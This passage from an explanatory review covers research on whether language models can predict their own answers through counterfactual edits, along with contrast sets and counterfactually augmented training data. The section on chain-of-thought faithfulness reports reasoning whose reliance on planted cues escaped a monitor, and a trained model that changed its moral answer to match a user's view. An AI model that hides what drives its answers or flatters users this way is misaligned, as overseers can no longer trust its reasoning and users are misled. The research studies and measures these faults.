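Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also covered ordinary text, using seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets. In their main results, where the prompt simply asked for a revised input, validity ranged from 42 to 99 per cent on sentences from film reviews but never exceeded 13 per cent on school mathematics problems. In one problem, a Llama model had to revise the contents of a care package so that its answer would change from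 16 pounds to 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh session. The mathematics results are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a model that cannot work backwards from an answer will fail even if it can predict its own answers well.

The same experiments show why the fresh session matters. When the earlier conversation was kept in the context, the validity of Mistral Small's revised mathematics problems rose from 0 to 86 per cent, probably because that conversation included the number the model was supposed to reach.

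In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, the larger of the two Llama models is ahead on all six datasets, although they write that smaller models tend to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also found that size helps. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and natural language inference, and validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made a greater share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

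Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler explanation is that a large model classifies most reviews correctly, so an edit that reverses the true sentiment will usually reverse its answer too. To write that edit, the model has to understand the review but doesn't need to know anything about itself. This explanation works less well for the income task, because knowing about American incomes doesn't reveal the exact age at which a particular model switches its answer.

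Asking a model for its reasons before it edits a text can make the edits look better than they are. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models name the decisive words first, the edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they changed the models' answers less often. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' experiments, a similar prompt had no consistent effect on validity. It raised Mistral Small's validity on mathematics from 0 to more than 70 per cent, but lowered the larger Llama model's from 90 to 47 per cent on decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan.

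### Predicting a model from its stated reasons

People ask a model for a reason more often than for an edited input. Counterfactuals can test a reason too, because it implies how the model should answer related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the simulatability test to language models. A reader uses a model's explanation to predict its answer to a different question, or decides that the explanation does not imply an answer. An explanation is precise if these predictions are right, and general if it also applies well beyond the original question. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) reports that people in Chen and colleagues' study found the explanations very convincing, but that this did not correlate with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers.

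Readers can also fall back on their own knowledge when predicting a model's answers. In an example from the 2023 work, a model's output explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The reader must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

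Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, dealt with this as Hase and Bansal had with human readers, by having five language models make each prediction with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the score is 6/20, or 30 per cent. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as health, employment and moral dilemmas, and each counterfactual differed from the original in at most two features. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than those in the 2025 tests of self-generated edits. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent.

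The explanations could also mislead predictors. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

To test whether a model's own explanation is better than another model's, the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for the Gemma 3 models. All five families showed a drop, with confidence intervals that exclude zero, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behaviour that other models'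 explanations lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation.

### Training models to do better

If a good explanation lets a reader predict a model's answers, developers can use the accuracy of those predictions as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026) applied this idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* to the reasoning that models write before answering. They planted cues in questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checked whether removing the cue changed the model's answer. They then rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would answer without the cue. When the reasoning was misleading, the model rewrote it to acknowledge the cue's influence.

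On inference questions, a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected only 12 per cent of the answers that depended on a cue. After the model was trained, the monitor detected 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The training exposes the model's reliance on a cue but does not remove it. For example, when a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it was not, the trained model wrote that it would have called the act unacceptable but would adjust its answer to the user's opinion.

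The improvement was much smaller, about 2 percentage points, on general counterfactual questions without planted cues. Cues that argued against an answer also remained hard to detect. A combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues against it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used more varied training data. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 with "a" and "b". The researchers trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether such an edit would change their behaviour.

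Both models improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on planted cues, which they had not trained on. But they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which read the conversation and had no special access to them. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each trained on data about itself and data about the other, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The training therefore seems to have taught facts about a model's behaviour that another model could learn equally well.

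Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found signs that a model's explanations can track its current behaviour rather than just imitate its training data. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how its answers would change if a cue were removed, using its behaviour before training as the correct answers. A penalty kept its behaviour close to the original, but the behaviour still changed slightly. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. If the model had only been imitating its training data, its explanations would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new, as they did when the researchers removed the penalty.

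Interventions inside the network support this result. On the multiple-choice questions, changes to activations that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, likewise found that a trained Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of such interventions on itself better than other trained models did. These tasks were narrower than the investigations by Karvonen and colleagues, so a model may be able to learn to report on some of its behaviour but have no advantage on the rest.

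### No access, or no search?

The failures on the income, house-price and heart-disease tasks have two plausible explanations. The models may have no usable knowledge of where their boundaries lie, or they may have it but not use it unless the prompt makes them search. The 2025 experiments by Mayne and colleagues make it unlikely that the models failed because they could not compare distances or because their boundaries were too unstable to locate. In the test of comparing distances, o3 picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. To test stability, the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of its failed revisions failed under every wording.

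Some evidence suggests that the models do not search. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the researchers found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. It compared distances carefully but often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. The researchers then gave it a six-step plan, which told it to consider at least five revisions and imagine answering each one in a new session. It followed the plan, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent, and its predictions about itself were often wrong. This result covers only one model on one task, but it is evidence against the idea that the original prompt was the main problem.

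*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) helps explain why it is difficult for a model to predict what it would answer in a fresh session. GPT-4.1 made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including those facts shifted the log-odds of a "yes" by 3.85 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47. When the prompt included the facts but asked what the model would have decided without them, its answers were even farther from those it actually gave without them, with a log-odds gap of 9.24. The gap was still 7.25 when the model was shown a redacted version and told to consider only that text. Information already in the conversation seems to affect the model's answer even when the model is told to ignore it,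 and the same problem arises when a model predicts its answer to a revised prompt without running it.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35 per cent of cases, and it usually left those details out of the question it sent. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a correctly redacted question, the models mostly accepted it.

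For the models in these experiments, lack of access therefore seems the better explanation of the failures within a single conversation. The training results suggest that this limit is not fixed, although *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model can predict itself better than others can without any explicit awareness of how it processes information. A model that can query a fresh copy of itself can find its boundary without such awareness. In the example with a single threshold at age 30, it could start with the 70 possible ages above 26, halve the range with each question, and find the threshold in at most seven questions.

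## What do contrast sets reveal that ordinary test sets miss?

An ordinary test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and has the same gaps, so a model can score well on it while using a wrong rule, such as the toy model's penalty for horror films.

Real datasets have gaps like this, often because of their writers' habits. Gardner and colleagues note that in SNLI, a widely used inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur when the second sentence follows from the first. These words have nothing to do with inference, but a model that rules out "follows" whenever it sees the word "cat" will do well both in training and on the test. In DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, the most common answer to "How many...?" is 2. Questions about which event came first tend to follow the order of the paragraph.

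A larger test set from the same source would repeat the same correlations between misleading cues and correct answers. A contrast set changes the correct answer but leaves those cues in place, so the cues point to the wrong answer.

### Building a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who made a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know best what it is meant to test. These people first list the phenomena the dataset should test. They then pick examples from the test set and make a small change to each, usually one that changes the true label. For DROP, the list led to three kinds of edit: adding a step of reasoning to a question, reversing part of its meaning (such as "shortest" to "longest"), and changing the order of events.

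They make these edits without looking at any model's output, because otherwise the edits would gradually become a collection of one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues accept a few trial runs with a model to decide which phenomena are worth the effort, but they keep those runs separate from the editing. They would also like contrast sets to be released with the dataset, before anyone has built models whose known weaknesses could influence the edits.

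In NLVR2, each example has two photographs and a sentence, and the model must decide whether the sentence is true of the photographs. One true sentence says that two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. To build the contrast set, editors changed the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored", and each change made the sentence false. They also kept the sentence and replaced a photograph with a similar one that made it false.

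Suppose a model checks only whether the photographs show dogs. It correctly accepts the original sentence and rejects the one about cats, but it wrongly accepts the sentences about three dogs and about differently coloured dogs. It gets two of the four sentences right, yet it gets full marks on the ordinary test, which contains only the original.

For most of the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited, each example took one to three minutes on average, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. In NLVR2, an edit to a sentence took about 30 seconds and a new photograph about two minutes. Some datasets took much longer. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking edits to 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes per review.

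### Contrast consistency

One can score a model on the edited examples by accuracy, as on any other test. Contrast consistency is stricter, because it counts whole sets:

consistency = (sets in which the model gets every example right) / (all sets).

In the results below, a set includes both the original example and the edits. The dog detector gets two of the four sentences right, but the set adds nothing to its consistency.

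The difference between accuracy and consistency is largest for a model that ignores whatever the editor changed. Given a pair with different true labels, such a model gives the same answer twice, so on a two-class task it is right exactly once. Its accuracy over all the pairs is 50 per cent and its consistency is zero. Random guessing would also give an accuracy of 50 per cent, but would get both members of a pair right a quarter of the time. Consistency below 25 per cent on such pairs is therefore a sign that the model is giving the same answer to both members rather than guessing at random.

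Consistency also falls as sets get larger, even if the model has no systematic fault. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both members of a pair right 0.9² = 81 per cent of the time and all members of a set of four right 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent. So a consistency of 66 per cent on sets of four could come from independent errors or from a systematic fault.

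For pairs, the two accuracies help distinguish these cases. If a model is right on a share *a* of the originals and a share *c* of the edits, independent errors would give a consistency of *a* × *c*. A much lower score means that the model tends to get one member of a pair right when it gets the other wrong. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) takes a more direct approach by recording both answers for every pair. If A is the correct answer to the original and B is the correct answer to the edit, AB means the model got both right, and AA means it kept its first answer when it should have changed it.

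### What the first contrast sets showed

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues tested a model at or near the state of the art on each of ten datasets. The models predate today's large language models, so the scores in the table are out of date. All scores are percentages, but the measure varies by dataset. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The last column shows people's scores on a sample of at least 100 original examples and one edited version of each.

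| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency | People (original, edited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | |
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3, 93.9 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | |
| UD English: grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5, 90.3 |
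| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | |
| Quoref: who or what does a word refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2, 88.4 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0, 73.0 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions from web searches | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | |

Every model did worse on the edited examples. The sizes of the drops are not comparable between rows because the datasets, models and kinds of edit differ.

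The edited examples could simply be harder, and the human scores help check this. On film reviews, the model's score fell 9.6 points and people's fell 0.4, so difficulty explains almost none of the model's drop. On Quoref, the model's score fell 15.1 points and people's fell 6.8, so the edits probably made the questions harder, and part of the model's drop may come from that difficulty rather than from gaps in the data. The human scores came from the researchers themselves, who answered questions their colleagues had edited, and they cover only four of the datasets.

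DROP was not among the four, although it had the largest drop and its editors had deliberately added reasoning steps to some questions. The added steps cannot be the main reason for the drop, because when Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edits by type, the model did best on the questions with extra steps, with an F1 of 67.5. It scored 53.2 where the edit reversed part of the question's meaning. It did worst, at 47.3, where the edit changed the order of events, which broke a known pattern in the data.

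The clearest case is the parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". Changing the phrase to "with great urgency" makes it belong to "demanded". The editor wrote 150 such pairs, and the parser got both sentences right in only 17.3 per cent of them. It was right on 64.7 per cent of the originals and 46.0 per cent of the edits, so it got exactly one sentence right in 76 per cent of the pairs and neither in about 7 per cent. If its errors on the two sentences had been independent, it would have got both right in about 30 per cent of the pairs.

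A parser would produce this pattern if it attached the phrase to the same word whatever the phrase contained. Gardner and colleagues conclude that when "with" follows "demanded" and "talks", the parser consistently favours one of those two words and makes little use of the others. Yet this type of parser scores 95.7 per cent on a standard test of English grammar. An ordinary test set could miss the problem because any particular run of three words is rare, and is unlikely to appear twice with different correct answers.

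### Why a perfect score proves little

A contrast set can expose faults in a model but cannot rule out others, because nobody can label every possible input close to a film review, so most go untested. Gardner and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on how well the model's decision boundary matches the true one. Ordinary tests cannot rule out faults either, but this is easier to forget with a test meant to be thorough.

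How much a contrast set reveals also depends on which examples the experts start with and what they change. In the toy film classifier example, an expert might change "amazing" to "dreadful" in the description of the amazing romance. The model correctly labels the dreadful romance negative, so it is consistent on this pair. If the expert instead changes "dreadful" to "amazing" for the horror film, the model labels the edited version incorrectly.

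Choosing which edits to make is especially hard for datasets like BoolQ. Its questions come from search engine queries, so there is no clear list of phenomena that the dataset should test, and its 70 contrast sets reflect the editors' own ideas about what matters.

The edit can also introduce a new cue, as in the Winograd schemas where "racecar" gave away "fast". A model could then answer both members of a pair correctly for the wrong reason. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* similarly warns that its own scores have this limit, since a model that changes its answer correctly may still have used a shortcut.

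### Edits made by rule

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could write contrast sets, because a program usually has to be able to do the task already in order to edit an example so that its correct answer changes. Two projects avoided this problem by using information that people had already prepared.

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the photograph with their properties and positions. To edit "Is there a fence near the puddle?", a program replaces "fence" with an object that the graph does not contain, such as a wall. The correct answer to the new question is then "no", and no person or model has to look at the photograph to determine it. The program covered six question patterns, which account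 for about 22 per cent of the validation set.

When a question mentions two objects, the program replaces one with an object that often appears near the other in other photographs. A model that has learned which objects go together, instead of using the image, will tend to answer the new question wrongly. The accuracy of LXMERT, the model that Gardner and colleagues had tested on NLVR2, dropped from 83.9 to 67.2 per cent, and that of a second model, MAC, from 64.9 to 51.5. On one question pattern, about the relative position of two objects, MAC fell from 71 to 38 per cent, which is worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question. This happens when a model often repeats its old answer after the correct answer has changed.

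In the same experiment, consistency depended heavily on the size of the set. LXMERT got 66 per cent of the edits right with one edit per question and 67 per cent with up to five, but its consistency fell from 63.4 to 46.1 per cent. The model had not changed, so a consistency score means little without the number of examples per set.

Errors in the scene graphs introduce errors into the test. Crowd workers answered 76.6 per cent of a sample of original questions correctly and 72.3 per cent of the edited ones, and Bitton and colleagues attribute most of this gap to objects that were missing from the graphs or wrongly included in them. But the models' accuracy fell by 13 and 17 points, far more than these errors could explain.

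For text, *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used a grammar of English that linguists had spent more than twenty years writing. The program parses a sentence, alters the representation of its meaning, generates new sentences from that, and uses the language model GPT-2 to select the most natural one. It then assigns the new label using fixed rules. For instance, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano". But if the sentences become "Alice will be driving a car" and "Alice was playing piano", the program labels the pair neutral, since she could do both.

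RoBERTa-large, trained on the inference dataset MNLI, got 93.2 per cent of the original pairs right but only 5.4 per cent of the pairs with this change of tense. It got 15.1 per cent right when "may" was added to the first sentence. It still got 91.0 per cent right when both sentences were turned into the passive, which doesn't change the label. The model seems to compare the words in the two sentences and make little use of tense.

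There are two reasons for caution about the 5.4 per cent. First, three experts agreed with only 76 per cent of the labels in a sample of label-changing edits. Under the rule for tenses, for example, "Alice died" would be compatible with "Alice will be eating". Second, the edits go beyond what MNLI contains. Among the pairs that the program could parse, none combined the future with the past, and only 0.6 per cent of sentences used "may" in this way. Gardner and colleagues advise against adding new challenges to a contrast set, and this one partly measures how a model performs on input unlike its training data.

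The other weakness is coverage, since the program could transform only about a fifth of the sentence pairs. The grammar fails more often on complicated sentences, so the test probably contains too many simple ones. Li and colleagues also report a "consistency" score that does not require correct answers, so it is not comparable with the scores from Gardner and colleagues. Both groups later trained models on edits of this kind, which raised scores on the edited tests.

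### Where current models stand

On short questions in plain text, strong language models now handle most edits that reverse the answer. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions with four variants each and tested models on them in April 2026. One variant reverses the answer, for example by changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?" after the premises "If it is raining, then the ground is wet. It is raining." GPT-5.4 answered both versions correctly for 98.6 per cent of the questions, and the weakest configuration did so for 92.3 per cent.

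The other variants, which mostly keep the answer and change the logical form, were harder. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3 per cent. If its errors had been independent at the original rate, it would have got all five right for about 95 per cent. Most of its failures came when the rule was replaced by its contrapositive, as in "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The model changes its answer when it should keep it, which is the opposite of the parser's fault. A contrast set whose edits all change the label would not reveal this error.

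More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4 per cent, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6 per cent. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 did much better on stacked negations but answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". Gu and Chen count all 119 answers as wrong and call them overcautious hedging. They checked the labels by hand but did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

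The newest models also make some mistakes on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups 544 prompts into families of four related questions about text and images. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of individual answers right. When they had to get every version right on all four runs, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. The best score was 92.4 per cent, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

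Each family has sixteen answers, so if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 3 per cent, only about 61 per cent of families would have no mistakes. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. These families are not strictly contrast sets, because a variant need not change the answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once, a practice that Gardner and colleagues avoided. The scores are probably lower than they would have been on easy questions picked without a model.

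Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in that exam, and paired tests of video show much larger failures. Krojer and colleagues' Minimal Video Pairs uses two nearly identical videos with the same question but different correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best models scored 40.2 per cent in June 2025, well below human performance.

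Three tests from 2026 follow the same principle. *PhysMind* (2026) reports a test using two videos whose objects start in the same positions but differ in a hidden physical property, which changes whether they touch. *What-If World* (2026) tests video generators by changing one physical condition and checking whether the two generated videos differ as they should. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives 11 video models pairs of starting images, such as two of a seesaw or a ring toss, that should lead to opposite outcomes.

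| Test | System | Videos scored singly | Videos scored in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysMind* | PhysMind, the best system | 59.6% | 27.1% |
| *PhysMind* | GPT-5.5 | | 22.4% |
| *PhysMind* | Random guessing | | 22.9% |
| *What-If World* | Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% |
| *What-If World* | Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% |
| *What-If World* | Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% |
| *The Flip Test* | 11 video models | | 5.7% to 18.3% |

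GPT-5.5 did no better on pairs than guessing. PhysMind looks moderately good on single videos, but its two scores imply that it got exactly one video right in about 65 per cent of the pairs, much like the parser of 2020. The models in *The Flip Test* did worse than guessing for the same reason. They failed 72 per cent of the real pairs and 89 per cent of the simulated ones by predicting the same outcome for both images.

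Scoring the video generators in pairs also changes which model looks best. Seedance 2.0 has a slight lead on single videos but comes last of the three on pairs. Its videos can look fine separately and still fail to reflect the changed condition. In *What-If World*, both videos passed every individual check in 314 cases, but in 13.1 per cent of those the judges found the physics wrong when they compared the two.

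A low paired score does not always mean that the model lacks the information. Winoground tests whether a model can match two images to two captions, such as captions that differ in who is kissing whom. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) reports that under the usual scoring, a version of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, got every match right in 9.0 per cent of cases. A method that considers the two members of a pair together raised this to 31.0 per cent. The model had already chosen the right caption for an image 31.0 per cent of the time, so much of the original failure came from how the test turned the model's outputs into answers.

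Public tests of this kind can also leak into training. In NaturalBench, each pair of images comes with two questions, and a model gets credit only if all four answers are right. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) used NaturalBench for both training and testing, and found 406 images in both parts of the released split. The affected pairs had to be discarded because a model trained on one of the images could answer correctly without making the comparison that the pair is supposed to require.

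## Does training on human-edited counterfactuals reduce reliance on spurious cues?

Training on examples like those in a contrast set might stop a model from learning a wrong rule. If the toy film classifier's training data had also included a dreadful romance and an amazing horror film, each genre would have appeared with both labels, so scoring the genre would not have helped the model.

Researchers call a training set with edited copies of this kind counterfactually augmented data. In principle, the copies can weaken a spurious cue that nobody has identified, because the editor only has to change what makes the label correct and leave the rest alone.

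### Rewriting film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two crowd workers, who had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. The researchers rejected bad revisions, then randomly chose one per review from those that remained, which left 1,707 pairs for training.

One of their models was a linear support vector machine, which adds up word scores much as the toy classifier does. Trained on the 1,707 original reviews, it classified 80.0 per cent of the original test reviews correctly but only 51.0 per cent of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. Trained only on revised reviews, it classified 91.2 per cent of the revised test reviews correctly but only 58.3 per cent of the original ones. Trained on both, it scored 83.7 per cent on the original reviews and 87.3 per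 cent on the revised ones.

Linear models trained on only the originals or only the revisions gave large weights to words like "horror" (negative) and "romantic" (positive). The workers had left these words in place, so in the combined data they occurred about equally often with both labels and stopped predicting sentiment. To check that the unedited text had helped predict sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained again. Three of the simpler models still classified 58 to 60 per cent of complete test reviews correctly, although the remaining training text was compatible with either sentiment.

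The score on revised reviews is weak evidence of a better model, since the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. BERT distinguished revised reviews from originals with 77.3 per cent accuracy, so the edits had a recognisable style. Reviews and posts from other sources make a better test. The table compares models trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them revisions, with models trained on 3,400 ordinary film reviews. Each cell lists the accuracy with revisions first.

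| Model | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple word-counting model | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
| ELMo, an early pretrained language model | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| Bi-LSTM, a small neural network | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

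The revisions helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon reviews, where ordinary data did better by 0.7 points. Naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM gained the most, at 8 to 17 points, while BERT gained 4 to 5. This is good evidence for the method because the training sets with revisions contained only half as many independent reviews.

### Three baselines

Later experiments contradict these results less than they seem to, because they compare augmented data with different baselines. Kaushik and colleagues' other dataset illustrates the possible comparisons. It began with about 1,700 sentence pairs from the inference dataset SNLI. Workers edited the first sentence of each pair, and separately the second, to fit each of the other two labels. With the originals, this made 8,300 pairs.

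| Baseline | What the 8,300 augmented pairs compete with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | The 1,700 original pairs | Whether edits are worth adding to data one already has |
| Equal size | 8,300 ordinary pairs | Whether an edit teaches a model more than a new example does |
| Equal cost | As many ordinary pairs as the same money would buy | Whether to pay for edits or for new examples |

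The support vector machine's jump from 51.0 to 87.3 per cent on revised reviews is measured against training on the seed data alone. The extra data explains little of the jump, because training on 3,400 ordinary reviews raised the score to only 54.3 per cent. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results compare training sets of equal size. None of these results takes cost into account.

### The challenge from sentence pairs

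Some of the results on sentence pairs were also encouraging. Models can often guess an SNLI label from the second sentence alone because of how people worded it. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the second sentence got 60.2 per cent of SNLI test pairs right after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0 per cent after training on the augmented set. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7 per cent. In the augmented data, the same second sentence often appeared with different first sentences and different labels, so its wording was a less reliable guide to the label.

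But Kaushik and colleagues did not test their inference models on data from another source. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran such a test on MNLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. SNLI's first sentences describe scenes, whereas MNLI's come from ten varied sources. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on each of five samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on the 1,700 seed pairs, with 20 runs for each training set.

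Models trained on the augmented data did better than those trained on the seed data, but no better than those trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, plausibly because edits repeat most of the original's wording. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size and 21,500 in the seed pairs.

Huang and colleagues also used a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair. The phrase doesn't change the correct answer, but it contains "not", a word that often appears in SNLI pairs labeled as contradictions. The model trained on augmented data did worse than either of the others, including the one trained on a fifth as many pairs. On most of the other diagnostic tests, augmented and ordinary data of the same size gave similar results.

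Two later studies repeated the comparison and got different results. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that augmented data made almost no difference to BERT's accuracy on MNLI (60.2 per cent, against 59.7 with ordinary data) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0. They suggest that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, could already learn from ordinary examples what the edits were meant to add. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that augmented data generally beat ordinary data of the same size on both sentiment and inference, except for the Bi-LSTM on inference. Its RoBERTa scored 71.0 per cent on MNLI after training on augmented data, close to Joshi and He's 70.0. The results therefore seem to differ mainly in how well RoBERTa does with ordinary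 data.

The comparisons above use training sets of equal size. The same 2023 work found that adding edited pairs to the seed data raised MNLI accuracy from 54.3 to 63.5 per cent for BERT and from 67.9 to 71.0 per cent for RoBERTa. Someone who already has edited pairs should probably use them, but these gains don't show that more are worth paying for.

### What an edit costs

Comparing training sets of equal size is a fair budget comparison only if an edit costs as much as a new example. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) included the cost of edits in its experiment. Crowd workers edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, adding or removing at most four words to try to reverse the answer, and other workers checked the results. Unlike the experts who wrote the first contrast sets, these workers could see how a model responded, and the instructions encouraged them to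 find edits that lowered its confidence in the right answer.

Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one cost r. If each original question and its edits form a cluster of c questions, a budget b pays for C clusters, where

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

Suppose the budget is 1,500 units and each cluster has four questions. If r is 1, each cluster takes 4 units, so the budget covers 375 clusters, or 1,500 questions. If r is one third, each cluster takes 2 units, so the budget covers 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions.

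Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on datasets built this way and found that edits were better value for money when an edit cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question. At a ratio of 0.6, they report gains of about 9 per cent on BoolQ's contrast sets and 4.5 per cent on questions from another dataset, MultiRC. When edits and new questions cost the same, cluster size made no difference on two of the three tests. This suggests that the advantage came mostly from having more questions, and that an edit was roughly as useful for training as a new question.

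The gains were measured on small tests. The MultiRC test had 260 questions, so a gain of 4.5 points would be about 12 more correct answers. Comparing the full training sets, which were nearly the same size, gave mixed results. Training on the edited collection instead of ordinary BoolQ raised accuracy on MultiRC from 70.3 to 76.5 per cent, but lowered it from 71.1 to 69.3 on the contrast sets and from 86.1 to 78.6 on BoolQ's own test. Training on both collections gave the best scores on MultiRC and the contrast sets, and did nearly as well on BoolQ's test as training on ordinary BoolQ alone.

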